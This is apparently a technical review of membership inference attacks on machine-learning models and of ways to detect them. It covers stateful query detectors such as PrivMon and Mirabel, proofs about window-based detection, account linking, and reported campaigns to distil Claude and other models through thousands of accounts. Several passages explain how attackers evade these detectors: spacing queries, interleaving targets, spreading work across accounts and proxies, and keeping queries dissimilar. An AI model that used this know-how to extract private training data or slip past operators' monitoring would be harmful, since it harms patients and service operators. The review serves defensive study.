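Real attacks don't always satisfy the condition $Q = P$. OSLO sends only one query, but that query is a distorted image, and a detector might recognise the distortion. An unmodified record can also stand out if it exactly matches one in the training data, which new patients' records rarely do. Suppose a log contains 100 attack queries and about 100,000 normal ones, one in ten of the attacker's targets is a member, and one in 1,000 normal queries matches a training record. Flagging every match would catch 10 of the attack queries, along with about 100 harmless ones. The operator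 would need a searchable copy of the training data, and the check would work badly for a model that learns from its own traffic. For example, a spam filter that trained on a newsletter yesterday will receive the same newsletter from honest users today, and the check would flag it.

When the content of the queries doesn't reveal an attack, an analyst must rely on the account, the timing and the volume. A clinic's account might be used to query someone who isn't a patient there. A new account might be used for one query and never again. If the attacker tests 5,000 people, the volume may look unusual even though each query looks normal. None of this helps much against an attacker who has a legitimate account and asks once about one person.

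### The dispute over how serious the threat is

If membership inference rarely works outside the laboratory, failing to detect it matters less. Jebreel and colleagues argue that it is a weak threat under realistic conditions. They evaluated 13 attacks across 61 combinations of attack and dataset. For each combination, they asked whether the target model avoided overfitting, whether it was accurate enough that someone might deploy it, whether the attack was precise when only 10% of the candidates were members, and whether an attacker would have the resources to run it.

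No attack passed all four tests on any dataset, and only 16 of the 61 combinations met the 95% precision requirement. Many studies had tested attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the results look better. An attack's precision falls when members are rare, just as a detector's does when attacks are rare, so Jebreel and colleagues recalculated it with members making up 10% of the candidates. On a dataset of shopping records, LiRA identified 4.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is therefore 98% if half the candidates are members, but only 82% if one in ten is.

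They also argue that no membership inference attack can prove anything new about a person's private attributes. Most training sets cover only part of a population, so someone else might share the details the attacker knows, and the target can plausibly deny being in the data. If the training set covers everyone, the attacker already knows the target is in it.

This argument is weaker when membership itself is private information. Everyone in the training data of the immunotherapy model described earlier had cancer, so learning that someone was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Jebreel and colleagues accept that such cases can violate privacy, but still require near-certainty before they count an attack as a real threat. An employer or insurer who wants to avoid people with cancer might act on much weaker evidence.

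The results of the review's tests also depend partly on how researchers ran the experiments. On CIFAR-10, LiRA identified about 2% of members with almost no false positives. It failed the review's tests because the target model was 90% accurate, while the best models reach 99.5%, and because the attack required many shadow models. A weak target model makes the result less informative, but it doesn't show that the attack would fail on a better one. The affordability test also rates any attack that needs two or more extra models as high-cost, which is reasonable for a large commercial model but less so for a small clinical one. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models for each clinical dataset, and the highly vulnerable patients they found are evidence against the review's conclusion.

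Attacks are also improving. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that identifies the records whose membership status is clearest, trains new shadow models that take those results into account, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, this raised the share of members that LiRA identified from 23% to 37% on CIFAR-100, and from 0.12% to 0.77% on a set of handwritten digits.

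The cascading attack leaves no more queries per target in the log than plain LiRA, because its extra work is all shadow training. But it infers each record's membership partly from the other records, and it stops once a round adds fewer than 30 near-certain findings. It is therefore suited to large batches of targets, which give the operator some query volume to look for. The proxy attack in the same work doesn't need a large batch. It trains its shadow models in advance and uses similar records to estimate how a model would behave if it had trained on the target.

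Getting good reference data may be the attacker's main difficulty. Haghifam, Smith and Ullman (2025) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* that in some settings an attacker needs many more samples than the model was trained on to do as well as someone who knows the distribution completely. This protects models trained on rare or private data, since few outsiders could collect enough of it. They conclude that current attacks may understate the risk where similar data is easy to get.

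The danger of membership inference looks small for an average person in a large training set. It is harder to dismiss for an unusual patient in a small, sensitive dataset. That patient is also the most likely target of an attack that needs only one ordinary query, so the most harmful attacks may be the hardest for the operator to detect.

### Large language models

The review by Jebreel and colleagues leaves language models to future work. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) notes that the membership signal is hard to isolate in these models because their training sets are so large and members resemble non-members so closely. Many early attacks succeeded because the tests used old documents as members and newer ones as non-members, so an attacker could do well just by recognising which documents were newer.

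Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, avoided this by drawing members and non-members at random from the same data. They trained over 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. When models saw each text once, as in ordinary training, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. In another test, showing a small model half as much text twice raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

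In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of a single exposure. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, after inserting one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. The institute's released model had trained on the same data without the insertions, so it was an almost perfect reference, better than any real attacker would have.

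One exposure gave an AUC of only 0.767 on documents the model had not seen before. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack caught 3.8% of members. If one candidate in 500 were a member, more than 99 of every 100 documents it flagged would be false positives. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack did better on short, formulaic text and caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Repetition mattered more, raising the detection rate among scientific papers from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the last two figures rest on only about 100 pairs each. If a model trains on its users' queries, a contract that somebody pastes into it every week could become detectable in this way.

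Collections are much easier to identify as training data than single documents. With the near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection. The non-members must be the same type of document, because training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting papers it had never seen. In a log, such a test might look like one account submitting dozens of articles from the same source, but a publisher checking for copyright infringement could leave the same record. The requests' settings may still stand out, because the attack needs the probability of every token, which few ordinary users ask for.

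An attacker who asks about a record before and after an update is using the model's previous version as a reference. Banaei and colleagues tested a similar approach, with the model from before the late training stage as the reference, and got an AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.519 for the same score without a reference. Their two versions were 50 billion tokens of training apart, so versions a few hours apart would probably make a better comparison.

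Timing could also be a clue. The effect of one exposure faded with further training, to about 68% of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. An attacker checking whether an update's training data included a certain document therefore has reason to query the model soon after the update. A burst of repeated queries just after a release is worth investigating, though honest users may also retry old questions to see whether the new version has improved.

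## Detecting membership inference by comparing queries

Most label-only membership inference attacks send many altered copies of one record, so a stateful detector can look for these attacks by measuring how similar each query is to earlier ones.

*PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first system built to detect privacy attacks on models that return only labels. The system reads queries as they arrive and can reject one before the model answers. It doesn't need the model's weights or training data, so an operator can add it to a model already in service.

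### How PrivMon judges a query

PrivMon works on images and takes each new query through five steps.

1. It runs the picture through AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, and keeps the network's internal activity as a feature vector $\phi(x)$. Two pictures that look alike to a person usually get similar vectors.
2. It turns the vector into a code of 2,048 bits. Each bit records which side of a random plane the vector falls on. This method, called locality-sensitive hashing, gives similar pictures similar codes.
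3. It adds the code to a window of the last 5,000 queries and drops the oldest.
4. It searches the window for the $K$ most similar earlier queries, with $K = 2$.
5. It averages the distances $d_1, \dots, d_K$ to those queries and flags the new one if the mean is no higher than a threshold $T$:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d_i \le T$$

Ko and colleagues used $T = 350$ in all their tests, which appears to be a number of differing bits. A random plane separates two vectors at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so 350 bits out of 2,048 would correspond to an angle of about 31 degrees. As an invented example, if the two nearest earlier queries differ from a new picture by 140 and 220 bits, the mean is 180, which is below $T$, so PrivMon flags the picture. If they differ by 610 and 690 bits, the mean is 650 and the picture goes through to the model.

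The number of neighbours matters because some attacks send only a few copies of a picture. Ko and colleagues also tried $K = 50$ neighbours in a slower version that compares full vectors. It made the attacks no better than guessing, but it also flagged 44% to 49% of harmless queries. This is probably because, in an attack with 11 copies of a picture, each copy has at most 10 close neighbours, so the other 40 are unrelated pictures and the threshold has to be loose enough to allow for them.

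Short codes also make the search fast. On one server with a single graphics card, PrivMon could process over 2.2 million 32-by-32-pixel images a day, or about 540,000 at 64 by 64, using less than 3 GB of memory.

### What PrivMon took from earlier detectors

PrivMon adapts a defence against adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An attacker who can see only the model's labels finds such inputs by searching for the decision boundary, and some membership inference attacks use the same search algorithms.

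*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the test that PrivMon uses, which measures the mean distance from a query to its nearest earlier queries. Their detector kept a separate history for each account. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of the training images if these were all sent in random order. Ko and colleagues thought this design was too slow for a large service because it compares each query with the whole stored history.

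*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation needed to compare queries and compared them across all accounts. It rounds off the pixel values, hashes short stretches of them, and keeps a small set of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint. If enough hashes match an earlier fingerprint, it flags the query. It detected most attacks after two to six of the thousands of queries they needed.

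Pixel comparison fails when the copies are shifted or rotated. Moving a picture one pixel to the left barely affects how it looks but changes the value at nearly every position. Chen and colleagues had already found that small rotations and shifts let attackers get past a detector that measures pixel distance, so they trained a network to do the comparison. Ko and colleagues used AlexNet for the same reason. In their tests, Blacklight's AUC was 0.50 on shifted copies, no better than guessing, and about 0.55 on rotated ones.

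### Results on image classifiers

Ko and colleagues tested four membership inference attacks. Two of them, HopSkipJump and QEBA, search for the decision boundary and took about 4,000 to 5,000 queries per picture. The other two send shifted or rotated copies of the picture and took only 5 and 11 queries. The models classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 or traffic signs from GTSRB.

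To measure the AUC, Ko and colleagues let the attacker continue querying after being detected. In a separate test, PrivMon did not answer flagged queries, and the attacker had to stop. Attack success is the share of pictures whose membership the attacker identifies correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Attack | Data | AUC | Attack success without PrivMon | Attack success with PrivMon | False positive rate |
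|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJump | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.955 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| HopSkipJump | GTSRB | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.500 | 1.8% |
| QEBA | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.500 | 0.0% |
| QEBA | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.509 | 0.0% |
| QEBA | GTSRB | 0.999 | 0.965 | 0.500 | 0.4% |
| Shifted copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.882 | 0.793 | 0.535 | 1.9% |
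| Shifted copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.916 | 0.739 | 4.5% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.808 | 0.500 | 1.6% |
| Rotated copies | CIFAR-100 | 0.951 | 0.938 | 0.573 | 3.8% |

PrivMon stopped the boundary searches almost completely. It allowed the first query but detected the second, when the attacker still needed thousands more.

The lower AUCs for shifted and rotated copies are close to the best that any comparison with earlier queries could achieve. The first copy of a picture has nothing similar before it, so if it looks like normal traffic, the detector can only guess. Suppose the attacker sends $n$ copies and the detector ranks all the others perfectly. Then

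$$\text{AUC} = \frac{n-1}{n}\times 1 + \frac{1}{n}\times\frac{1}{2} = 1 - \frac{1}{2n}$$

which is 0.90 for 5 copies and about 0.955 for 11. PrivMon scored about 0.88 and 0.95. A better measure of similarity would therefore add little against these attacks. With a single query, the formula gives 0.5, the limit for one ordinary query.

The weakest result is for shifted copies on CIFAR-100, where the attacker was still right 73.9% of the time. The first answer, which PrivMon can't withhold, may explain part of this. An overfitted model labels its training pictures correctly more often than new ones, so even one label is some evidence of membership. But this can't explain all of it, because the attack with rotated copies also gets a first answer, and its success rate fell to 57.3%.

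The false positive rates may be higher in a real service, because the harmless queries in the tests were varied pictures from research datasets, whereas real users may all send the same popular photograph on the same day. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that PrivMon would reject harmless queries if several users sent similar pictures within one window. They expect this to be rare, but did not test it on real traffic.

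### What the window guarantees

Because the window holds only recent queries, an attacker who works slowly might never have two copies in it at once. Ko and colleagues proved a limit on this. Suppose a service handles $Q$ queries a day and an attacker has to send $M$ attack queries within $T$ days. Then some window of $w$ consecutive queries contains at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{w}{\lceil QT/M \rceil} \right\rceil$$

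attack queries, where the brackets mean rounding up. To stay as thin as possible in every window, the attacker has to space the attack queries evenly, one in every $QT/M$. A window of $w$ queries then catches roughly $w$ divided by that gap.

In Ko and colleagues' example, the window holds 5,000 queries, the service handles 1 million a day, and the attacker sends 50,000 over 30 days. On average, one query in 600 comes from the attacker. That is 8.3 per window, so some window contains at least 9. To get down to one per window, the attacker would have to spread the 50,000 queries over 250 days.

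On a service with 1 billion queries a day, the gap is 600,000 and the formula gives 1. It therefore guarantees only that some window contains at least one attack query, which is true of any attack. A window of 5,000 queries covers about seven minutes of traffic at 1 million queries a day, but less than half a second at 1 billion.

The guarantee is also weaker on the smaller service than the example suggests, because PrivMon can match only copies of the same picture. The HopSkipJump attack averaged 4,233 queries per picture on CIFAR-10, so 50,000 queries would be enough to attack about 12 pictures. The table shows how the guarantee changes when $M$ counts only queries about one picture, still over 30 days.

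| Queries a day | Attack queries | Gap between them | Guaranteed in a window of 5,000 | Guaranteed in a window of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50,000 | 600 | 9 | 167 |
| 1 million | 4,233 (one picture, HopSkipJump) | 7,088 | 1 | 15 |
| 1 million | 5 (one picture, shifted copies) | 6,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 50,000 | 600,000 | 1 | 1 |

At 1 million queries a day, the five shifted copies could fall in separate windows of 5,000 queries within about half an hour. The guarantee is useful against attacks that need thousands of queries per record, but offers almost no protection against those that need only a few.

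An operator could use a larger window. Guaranteeing two attack queries in the last row of the table would take a window of just over 600,000 queries. At 256 bytes per code, that window would need only about 154 MB of storage, but it would also contain more harmless lookalikes. When Ko and colleagues tried windows of up to 105,000 queries, the AUC fell slightly once the window exceeded 45,000, which they attributed to similar harmless queries.

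The other option is to split the traffic among servers. A service with 1 billion queries a day would need several hundred servers like the one in Ko and colleagues' tests. Suppose it has 500, each with its own window of 5,000, and sends all of an account's queries to the same server. Each server handles 2 million queries a day, so an attacker with one account has a gap of 1,200, and the guarantee rises to 5. If the service instead assigns queries to servers at random, attack queries make up about the same share of each server's traffic as of the whole service's, so the guarantee stays at 1. Splitting by account also stops working if the attacker uses many accounts.

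### Attacks on many records at once

An attacker with many targets can push a query out of the window by querying the other targets, without having to wait. Ko and colleagues tested this with 2,500 pictures. The attacker sent one query about each picture before returning to the first, and there was one harmless query for every attack query. By the time the second copy of a picture arrived, 5,000 other queries had pushed the first copy out of the window.

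PrivMon missed 98% of the attack queries when the attack used shifted copies on CIFAR-10. Attack success was 0.778, almost as high as the 0.793 with no defence. With a window of 100,000, PrivMon missed 30% and attack success fell to 0.521, but the false positive rate rose from 2.3% to 5.0%.

PrivMon missed 30% of the queries, but about 20% were bound to get through because one query in five was the first copy of its picture and had no earlier copy to be compared with. With rotated copies, where the first copy is one query in 11, PrivMon missed about 9%, which is as few as could be expected.

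But the larger window succeeded partly because the attack was small. With five copies of each of 2,500 pictures and an equal number of harmless queries, the whole test came to about 25,000 queries, and the window could hold four times that many. A busier service or a longer list of targets would overflow it again. CIFAR-100 was also harder to protect, with attack success still at 0.650 for shifted copies and a false positive rate of 8.9%.

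This attacker did send 12,500 queries, though, so the volume might still stand out if they all came from one account.

### The trade-off with false positives

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved two limits on how many altered copies of an input a detector of adversarial examples can catch at a given false positive rate.

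The first applies to a simplified detector that rounds every number in an input and flags the input if the rounded version matches an earlier one. Each harmless picture has its own cell in the grid of rounded values. Let $F$ be the false positive rate and $D$ the detection rate for a noisy copy. Let $q$ be the probability that the noise carries a picture from the centre of its cell to somewhere outside. Then

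$$D \le 1 - q(1 - F)$$

If $q$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 1%, the detector can catch at most 40.6% of the copies. Cutting $F$ to 0.1% lowers the limit only to 40.1%, so in this model the limit depends far more on the amount of noise than on the false positive rate.

The second limit covers detectors that compare feature vectors, as PrivMon does. It assumes that the feature extractor multiplies the distance between any two pictures by a factor between $K_L$ and $K_U$. If $\bar{m}$ is the average distance between two harmless pictures and $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, then

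$$D \le \Pr\left(\lVert\delta\rVert \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{\bar{m}}{1-F}\right)$$

In the proof, the operator must keep the distance threshold at or below $K_U\bar{m}/(1-F)$ to limit false positives to $F$. The detector then catches a copy only if the noise is small enough to keep the copy within that threshold.

This result is more general but restricts detection very little in practice. The right-hand side of the inequality inside the brackets is never smaller than $\bar{m}$, so the limit falls below 100% only if the noise can be larger than the typical distance between two unrelated pictures. Attackers normally use much less noise, so the theorem does not rule out detecting them perfectly.

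Hooda and colleagues' experiments are therefore better evidence of the trade-off than their theorem. They tested Blacklight and a similar detector called PIHA, using up to a million harmless pictures. At every noise level, catching more copies meant flagging more harmless pictures, and noisier copies made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, both detectors did badly when the noise's standard deviation was above 0.01.

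In the same experiments, noisier queries also gave the attacker a worse estimate of which way to change the picture. Ko and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in membership inference when they tested attackers who knew PrivMon's design and kept their HopSkipJump queries dissimilar. PrivMon detected none of those queries, but attack success on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.86 to between 0.50 and 0.71.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both false positives and evasion to comparing each query with earlier ones one at a time. Two harmless queries can be similar by chance, and an attacker can vary queries just enough to avoid being flagged as similar. Later detectors therefore look for patterns across a whole sequence of queries.

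### Comparing the changes between queries

Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compare the changes from one query to the next instead of the queries themselves. If $x_{i-1}$ and $x_i$ are consecutive queries, the change between them is $\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}$. Delta Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

$$\text{DS}_i = \frac{\delta_{i-1}\cdot\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_{i-1}\rVert\,\lVert\delta_i\rVert}$$

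It is 1 if both changes go in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if the second reverses the first.

Suppose an attacker adds fresh random noise $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ to the same picture. The picture cancels out of the differences, which leaves the changes $u_2 - u_1$ and $u_3 - u_2$. With thousands of pixels, random noise vectors are almost exactly at right angles to one another and have almost the same length $\ell$. The top of the fraction is then about $-\ell^2$, and each change has length $\sqrt{2}\,\ell$, so

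$$\text{DS} \approx \frac{-\ell^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\ell\times\sqrt{2}\,\ell} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

In Park and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump did produce many values near −0.5, along with others near 1 and −1. The values for harmless pictures were widely scattered. The length $\ell$ cancels, so adding more noise doesn't hide the pattern. This avoids the weakness that Hooda and colleagues found in detectors that compare the pictures themselves.

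Park and colleagues' detector puts the last 256 values in a histogram, which a small neural network uses to classify whether an attack is under way. It detected at least 99.4% of the queries from each of six attacks that build adversarial examples. It raised no false alarms on CIFAR-10 pictures and flagged 0.03% of ImageNet pictures. It raised false alarms much more often on near-identical film frames, flagging 18% of them, compared with 25% for Blacklight and 26% for PIHA.

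Harmless queries sent between the attack queries break up the pattern. Detection stayed perfect with up to 1.5 harmless queries for each attack query, but fell to about 80% with two and to zero with ten. Park and colleagues brought it back above 99%, even at ten to one, by first discarding any query that doesn't resemble one of the previous 100. On a service with thousands of simultaneous users, attack queries would be a far smaller share of the traffic, so an operator would probably need to run the detector separately for each account.

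Park and colleagues didn't test membership inference. Their results should apply to boundary searches, since HopSkipJump is used both for membership inference and for the kind of attack they tested. The results probably don't apply to attacks with few queries, because filling the histogram takes 258 queries. The shifted and rotated attacks send 5 and 11 per picture, and the repeated-sampling attack described earlier sends about 100.

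Adaptive attackers, who study a detector and adjust their queries to evade it, have defeated several stateful detectors, so good results against fixed attacks can be misleading.

### Using the model's scores as well

Video frames are a problem because they are naturally similar. A security camera might legitimately send thousands of nearly identical pictures, but Ko and colleagues found that an attacker can use video frames of a subject instead of altered copies, with success rates of around 0.9. They therefore want PrivMon to flag similar frames, which would be the wrong choice for a service whose customers analyse video.

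*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses the model's confidence scores to distinguish someone searching for the decision boundary from a harmless source of similar queries, such as a camera. Someone searching for the boundary chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another over time, whereas a camera's next frame doesn't depend on the model's last answer. The detector first groups similar queries, using a comparison that includes some secret randomness, and then tests each group's scores for this dependence.

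On adversarial examples, the detector caught every attack sequence, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. An earlier detector caught 97%, with a false positive rate of 42%. The operator can set a looser similarity threshold in the first stage because the second stage can clear many of the harmless groups.

This would help with only some kinds of membership inference. In a boundary search, the attacker chooses queries based on the model's answers, so the scores should show the dependence. But an attacker who sends five shifted copies, or 100 copies with random noise, can choose them all in advance. The copies' scores might look as unrelated as a camera's, and the second stage could clear a group that the first had correctly flagged. An operator worried about membership inference would probably do better to treat dependent scores as extra evidence than to require them before raising an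 alarm.

Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler use of scores called boundary detection. It flags accounts that send many queries for which the model's top two answers have nearly equal confidence. It could catch a boundary search whose queries don't look alike, but an attacker could keep the number from each account low by spreading the queries across several accounts.

### Text, software and documents

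All these image detectors depend on a good measure of how similar two images are. AlexNet can't compare hospital records or letters, so an operator with other kinds of data needs another measure.

Malware classifiers often describe a program by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it calls a certain system function. An attacker can't change such a feature by 5%, as they could a pixel, so they have to add whole features while keeping the program working. Rashid and Such (2023) found in *MalProtect* that stateful detectors from other fields were much less effective at protecting malware classifiers. Their detector combines several signals, including the distance between queries, the features that queries share, and how unusual each query is. It reduced the success of evasion attacks by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware. Medical records also contain many yes-or-no fields,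 so a detector for them may need a similar redesign.

Ko and colleagues left text to future work, and the later tests on text cover related attacks. *Proactive Detection of Query Based Adversarial Scenarios in NLP Systems* presents a detector that compares each text with earlier ones to find sequences of queries that build adversarial examples, and reports a detection rate of over 99.9%. The prompts in the text-based membership attack described earlier should be at least as easy to match, because each is one token longer than the last. False positives could be a greater problem. Chat software often resends the whole conversation with each new message, so an honest user's prompts also extend one another, though usually by a sentence or more at a time.

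*Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Mirabel, a detector for systems that look up documents before answering. Mirabel compares each query with the stored documents instead of with earlier queries, so unlike PrivMon, it can flag an attacker's first query.

Mirabel assumes that an ordinary question is moderately similar to many documents, while a membership query is extremely similar to one. It measures the query's similarity to all $n$ documents, sets the highest value aside, and calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rest. It then estimates how high the top value could plausibly be by chance, and flags the query if the real top value exceeds

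$$\tau = \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n} + \frac{c\,\sigma}{\sqrt{2\ln n}}$$

The constant $c$ is about 2.97 if the operator accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm under the model's assumptions. With 10,000 documents, a mean similarity of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented numbers), the threshold is about 0.65. A general question about diabetes might have a similarity of 0.58 to its closest document and pass. A query that quotes half of one patient's letter might reach 0.85, and Mirabel would flag it.

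Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on collections of medical and scientific documents, using equal numbers of queries that should and should not be flagged. Against two attacks that quote the target document, Mirabel caught 93% to 100% of the queries about stored documents, and its overall accuracy was 84% to 99.5%. Its accuracy was 72% to 83% against a stealthier attack that asks 30 natural-sounding questions about a document. The researchers also asked the language model GPT-4o to spot suspicious queries, but it did no better than guessing against the stealthier attack.

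Mirabel's actual false positive rate can be much higher than its 5% setting. In the worst of the tests with quoting attacks, it caught every target query but was only 84.4% accurate overall, so it wrongly flagged about 31% of the other queries. Some of the wrongly flagged queries were attack queries about documents that weren't in the store, but many came from ordinary users.

Choi and colleagues limit the harm from false positives by having the system hide the closest document and answer from the rest, instead of rejecting the query. With five documents per answer, the share of correct answers on one set of general-knowledge questions fell only from 73% to 70%. An operator could tolerate many more false positives with this response than with blocking accounts.

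The method doesn't transfer directly to a model's training data, because a trained model can't exclude a single record for one query the way a retrieval system can exclude a document.

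## Linking accounts that work together

An attacker can get past most per-account checks by opening more accounts. If an attack needs $M$ queries a day and the operator investigates any account that sends more than $t$, the attacker can stay under the limit with $M/t$ accounts. The HopSkipJump attack took about 4,200 queries per picture, or 14 per account when split across 300 accounts. A stateful detector that keeps a separate history for each account has the same weakness, because each history contains only a small part of the attack.

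Account linking means finding the accounts that one person or organisation controls, so that the operator can analyse their queries together.

### Building a graph of accounts

The usual tool for linking accounts is a graph. Each account is a point, and a line (an edge) joins two accounts that share something unrelated accounts rarely share. Four kinds of evidence are common for drawing an edge.

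- Payment. Both accounts use the same card or billing details.
- Network address. Both connect from the same address, or from the same small block of addresses.
- Timing. Both start, pause and stop together. Software can count the minutes in which both accounts were active and compare this with the number it would expect by chance.
- Prompts. Both send near-identical inputs, which the operator can find with the same fingerprints and embeddings that stateful detectors use.

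Some links are much stronger than others. Two accounts on one home broadband line probably belong to the same household, while thousands of strangers may share a university's address. One way to weigh the evidence for an edge between accounts $a$ and $b$ is to add up a score for each feature $s$ that they share:

$$w_{ab} = \sum_s \log_{10}\frac{p(s \mid \text{same operator})}{p(s \mid \text{unrelated})}$$

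Suppose 30% of account pairs with the same operator share a card, but only one unrelated pair in a million does. A shared card then scores about 5.5. If synchronised timing appears in half of the pairs with the same operator and in one unrelated pair in 1,000, it adds about 2.7. Adding the scores assumes that the features are independent among unrelated accounts, but they often aren't. For example, colleagues in one office share both an address and working hours, so the sum overstates the evidence against them.

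The threshold for an edge has to be high because a service with 1 million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. A coincidence with odds of one in a million would therefore create about 500,000 false edges. Requiring a second, independent match that occurs by chance in one pair in 1,000 would leave about 500. Comparing every pair would also be slow, so software normally indexes accounts by card, address and fingerprint, and compares only those that have an entry in common.

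The next step is to cluster the accounts. The simplest method groups any two accounts joined by a chain of edges, but one stray edge, such as one between strangers who used the same café's wifi, can merge two large groups. Community-detection algorithms are more robust because they find sets of accounts with many edges among themselves and few to other accounts. The detector then pools each group's queries and scores them as if they came from a single account.

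### Ten accounts that look normal

Suppose a service that reads chest X-rays receives 1 million queries a day and returns only labels. An attacker wants to know which of 40 patients were in the training data, and the attack needs about ten slightly altered copies of each patient's X-ray. The attacker opens ten accounts and uses each one to send one copy of every X-ray.

Each account therefore sends 40 queries in a day, all about different patients, as a small clinic might. If the detector keeps a separate history for each account, no history contains two similar pictures. A shared window of 5,000 queries also misses the copies if the attacker spreads them over the day, because about 100,000 other queries separate one copy of a picture from the next.

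The accounts have other things in common, though.

| Accounts | Shared feature |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Payment card |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | Network address |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | Active in the same minutes, on different patients |

Accounts 4 and 7 each appear in two rows, so a chain of edges joins all ten. The 400 queries in their pooled log form 72,000 pairs from different accounts. If the similarity test wrongly matches one pair of unrelated X-rays in 10,000, the operator should expect about seven false matches. The ten copies of each patient's X-ray form 45 pairs, so the detector finds 1,800 matches across the 40 patients. At 400 queries a day, a window of 5,000 would hold more than 12 days of the group's traffic, so the attacker would have to work far more slowly to escape it.

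This works even if the linking is imperfect. Without account 4, the group would split into accounts 1 to 3 and accounts 5 to 10, but the first group would still contain three copies of every X-ray and the second would contain six.

A hospital group with ten branches might also share a card, an address and opening hours. Its pooled log would contain very few matches, because 40 patients wouldn't have an X-ray at all ten branches on the same day. Investigators can use the links only to choose which accounts to pool, and need evidence from the queries to identify an attack.

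### Campaigns to copy language models

The best-documented cases of account linking involve distillation, or training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but AI companies object when competitors do it covertly through accounts that break the terms of service. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Although distillation targets a model's abilities and membership inference targets its training data, in both cases the operator must find one attacker behind many accounts.

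In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The evidence linking accounts differed between campaigns. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, and their traffic had identical patterns and coordinated timing. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced it through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, using request metadata and signs in the infrastructure, and then checked the timing against MiniMax's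 public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic there within 24 hours.

Repeated prompts were another clue. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, look suspicious.

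Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. This complicates clustering accounts by shared cards and addresses, because those belong to the reseller. The resulting group may correctly identify the reseller's accounts and still contain many unrelated customers.

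Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives more examples of this mixing. One account that investigators first noticed for its biology research was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic also attributed to Alibaba over 151 million exchanges between May and July, most of them made through two pools of accounts. It found that some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly shifted its traffic to the second. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation and act against them together instead of banning them one at a time.

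OpenAI disclosed a similar case in September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company first saw low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it observed 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted a similar pattern of attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. What the users had in common was the kind of request they made, since they averaged only about four prompts each over the two busiest days.

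The averages show how little some accounts did.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July case, at its peak | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
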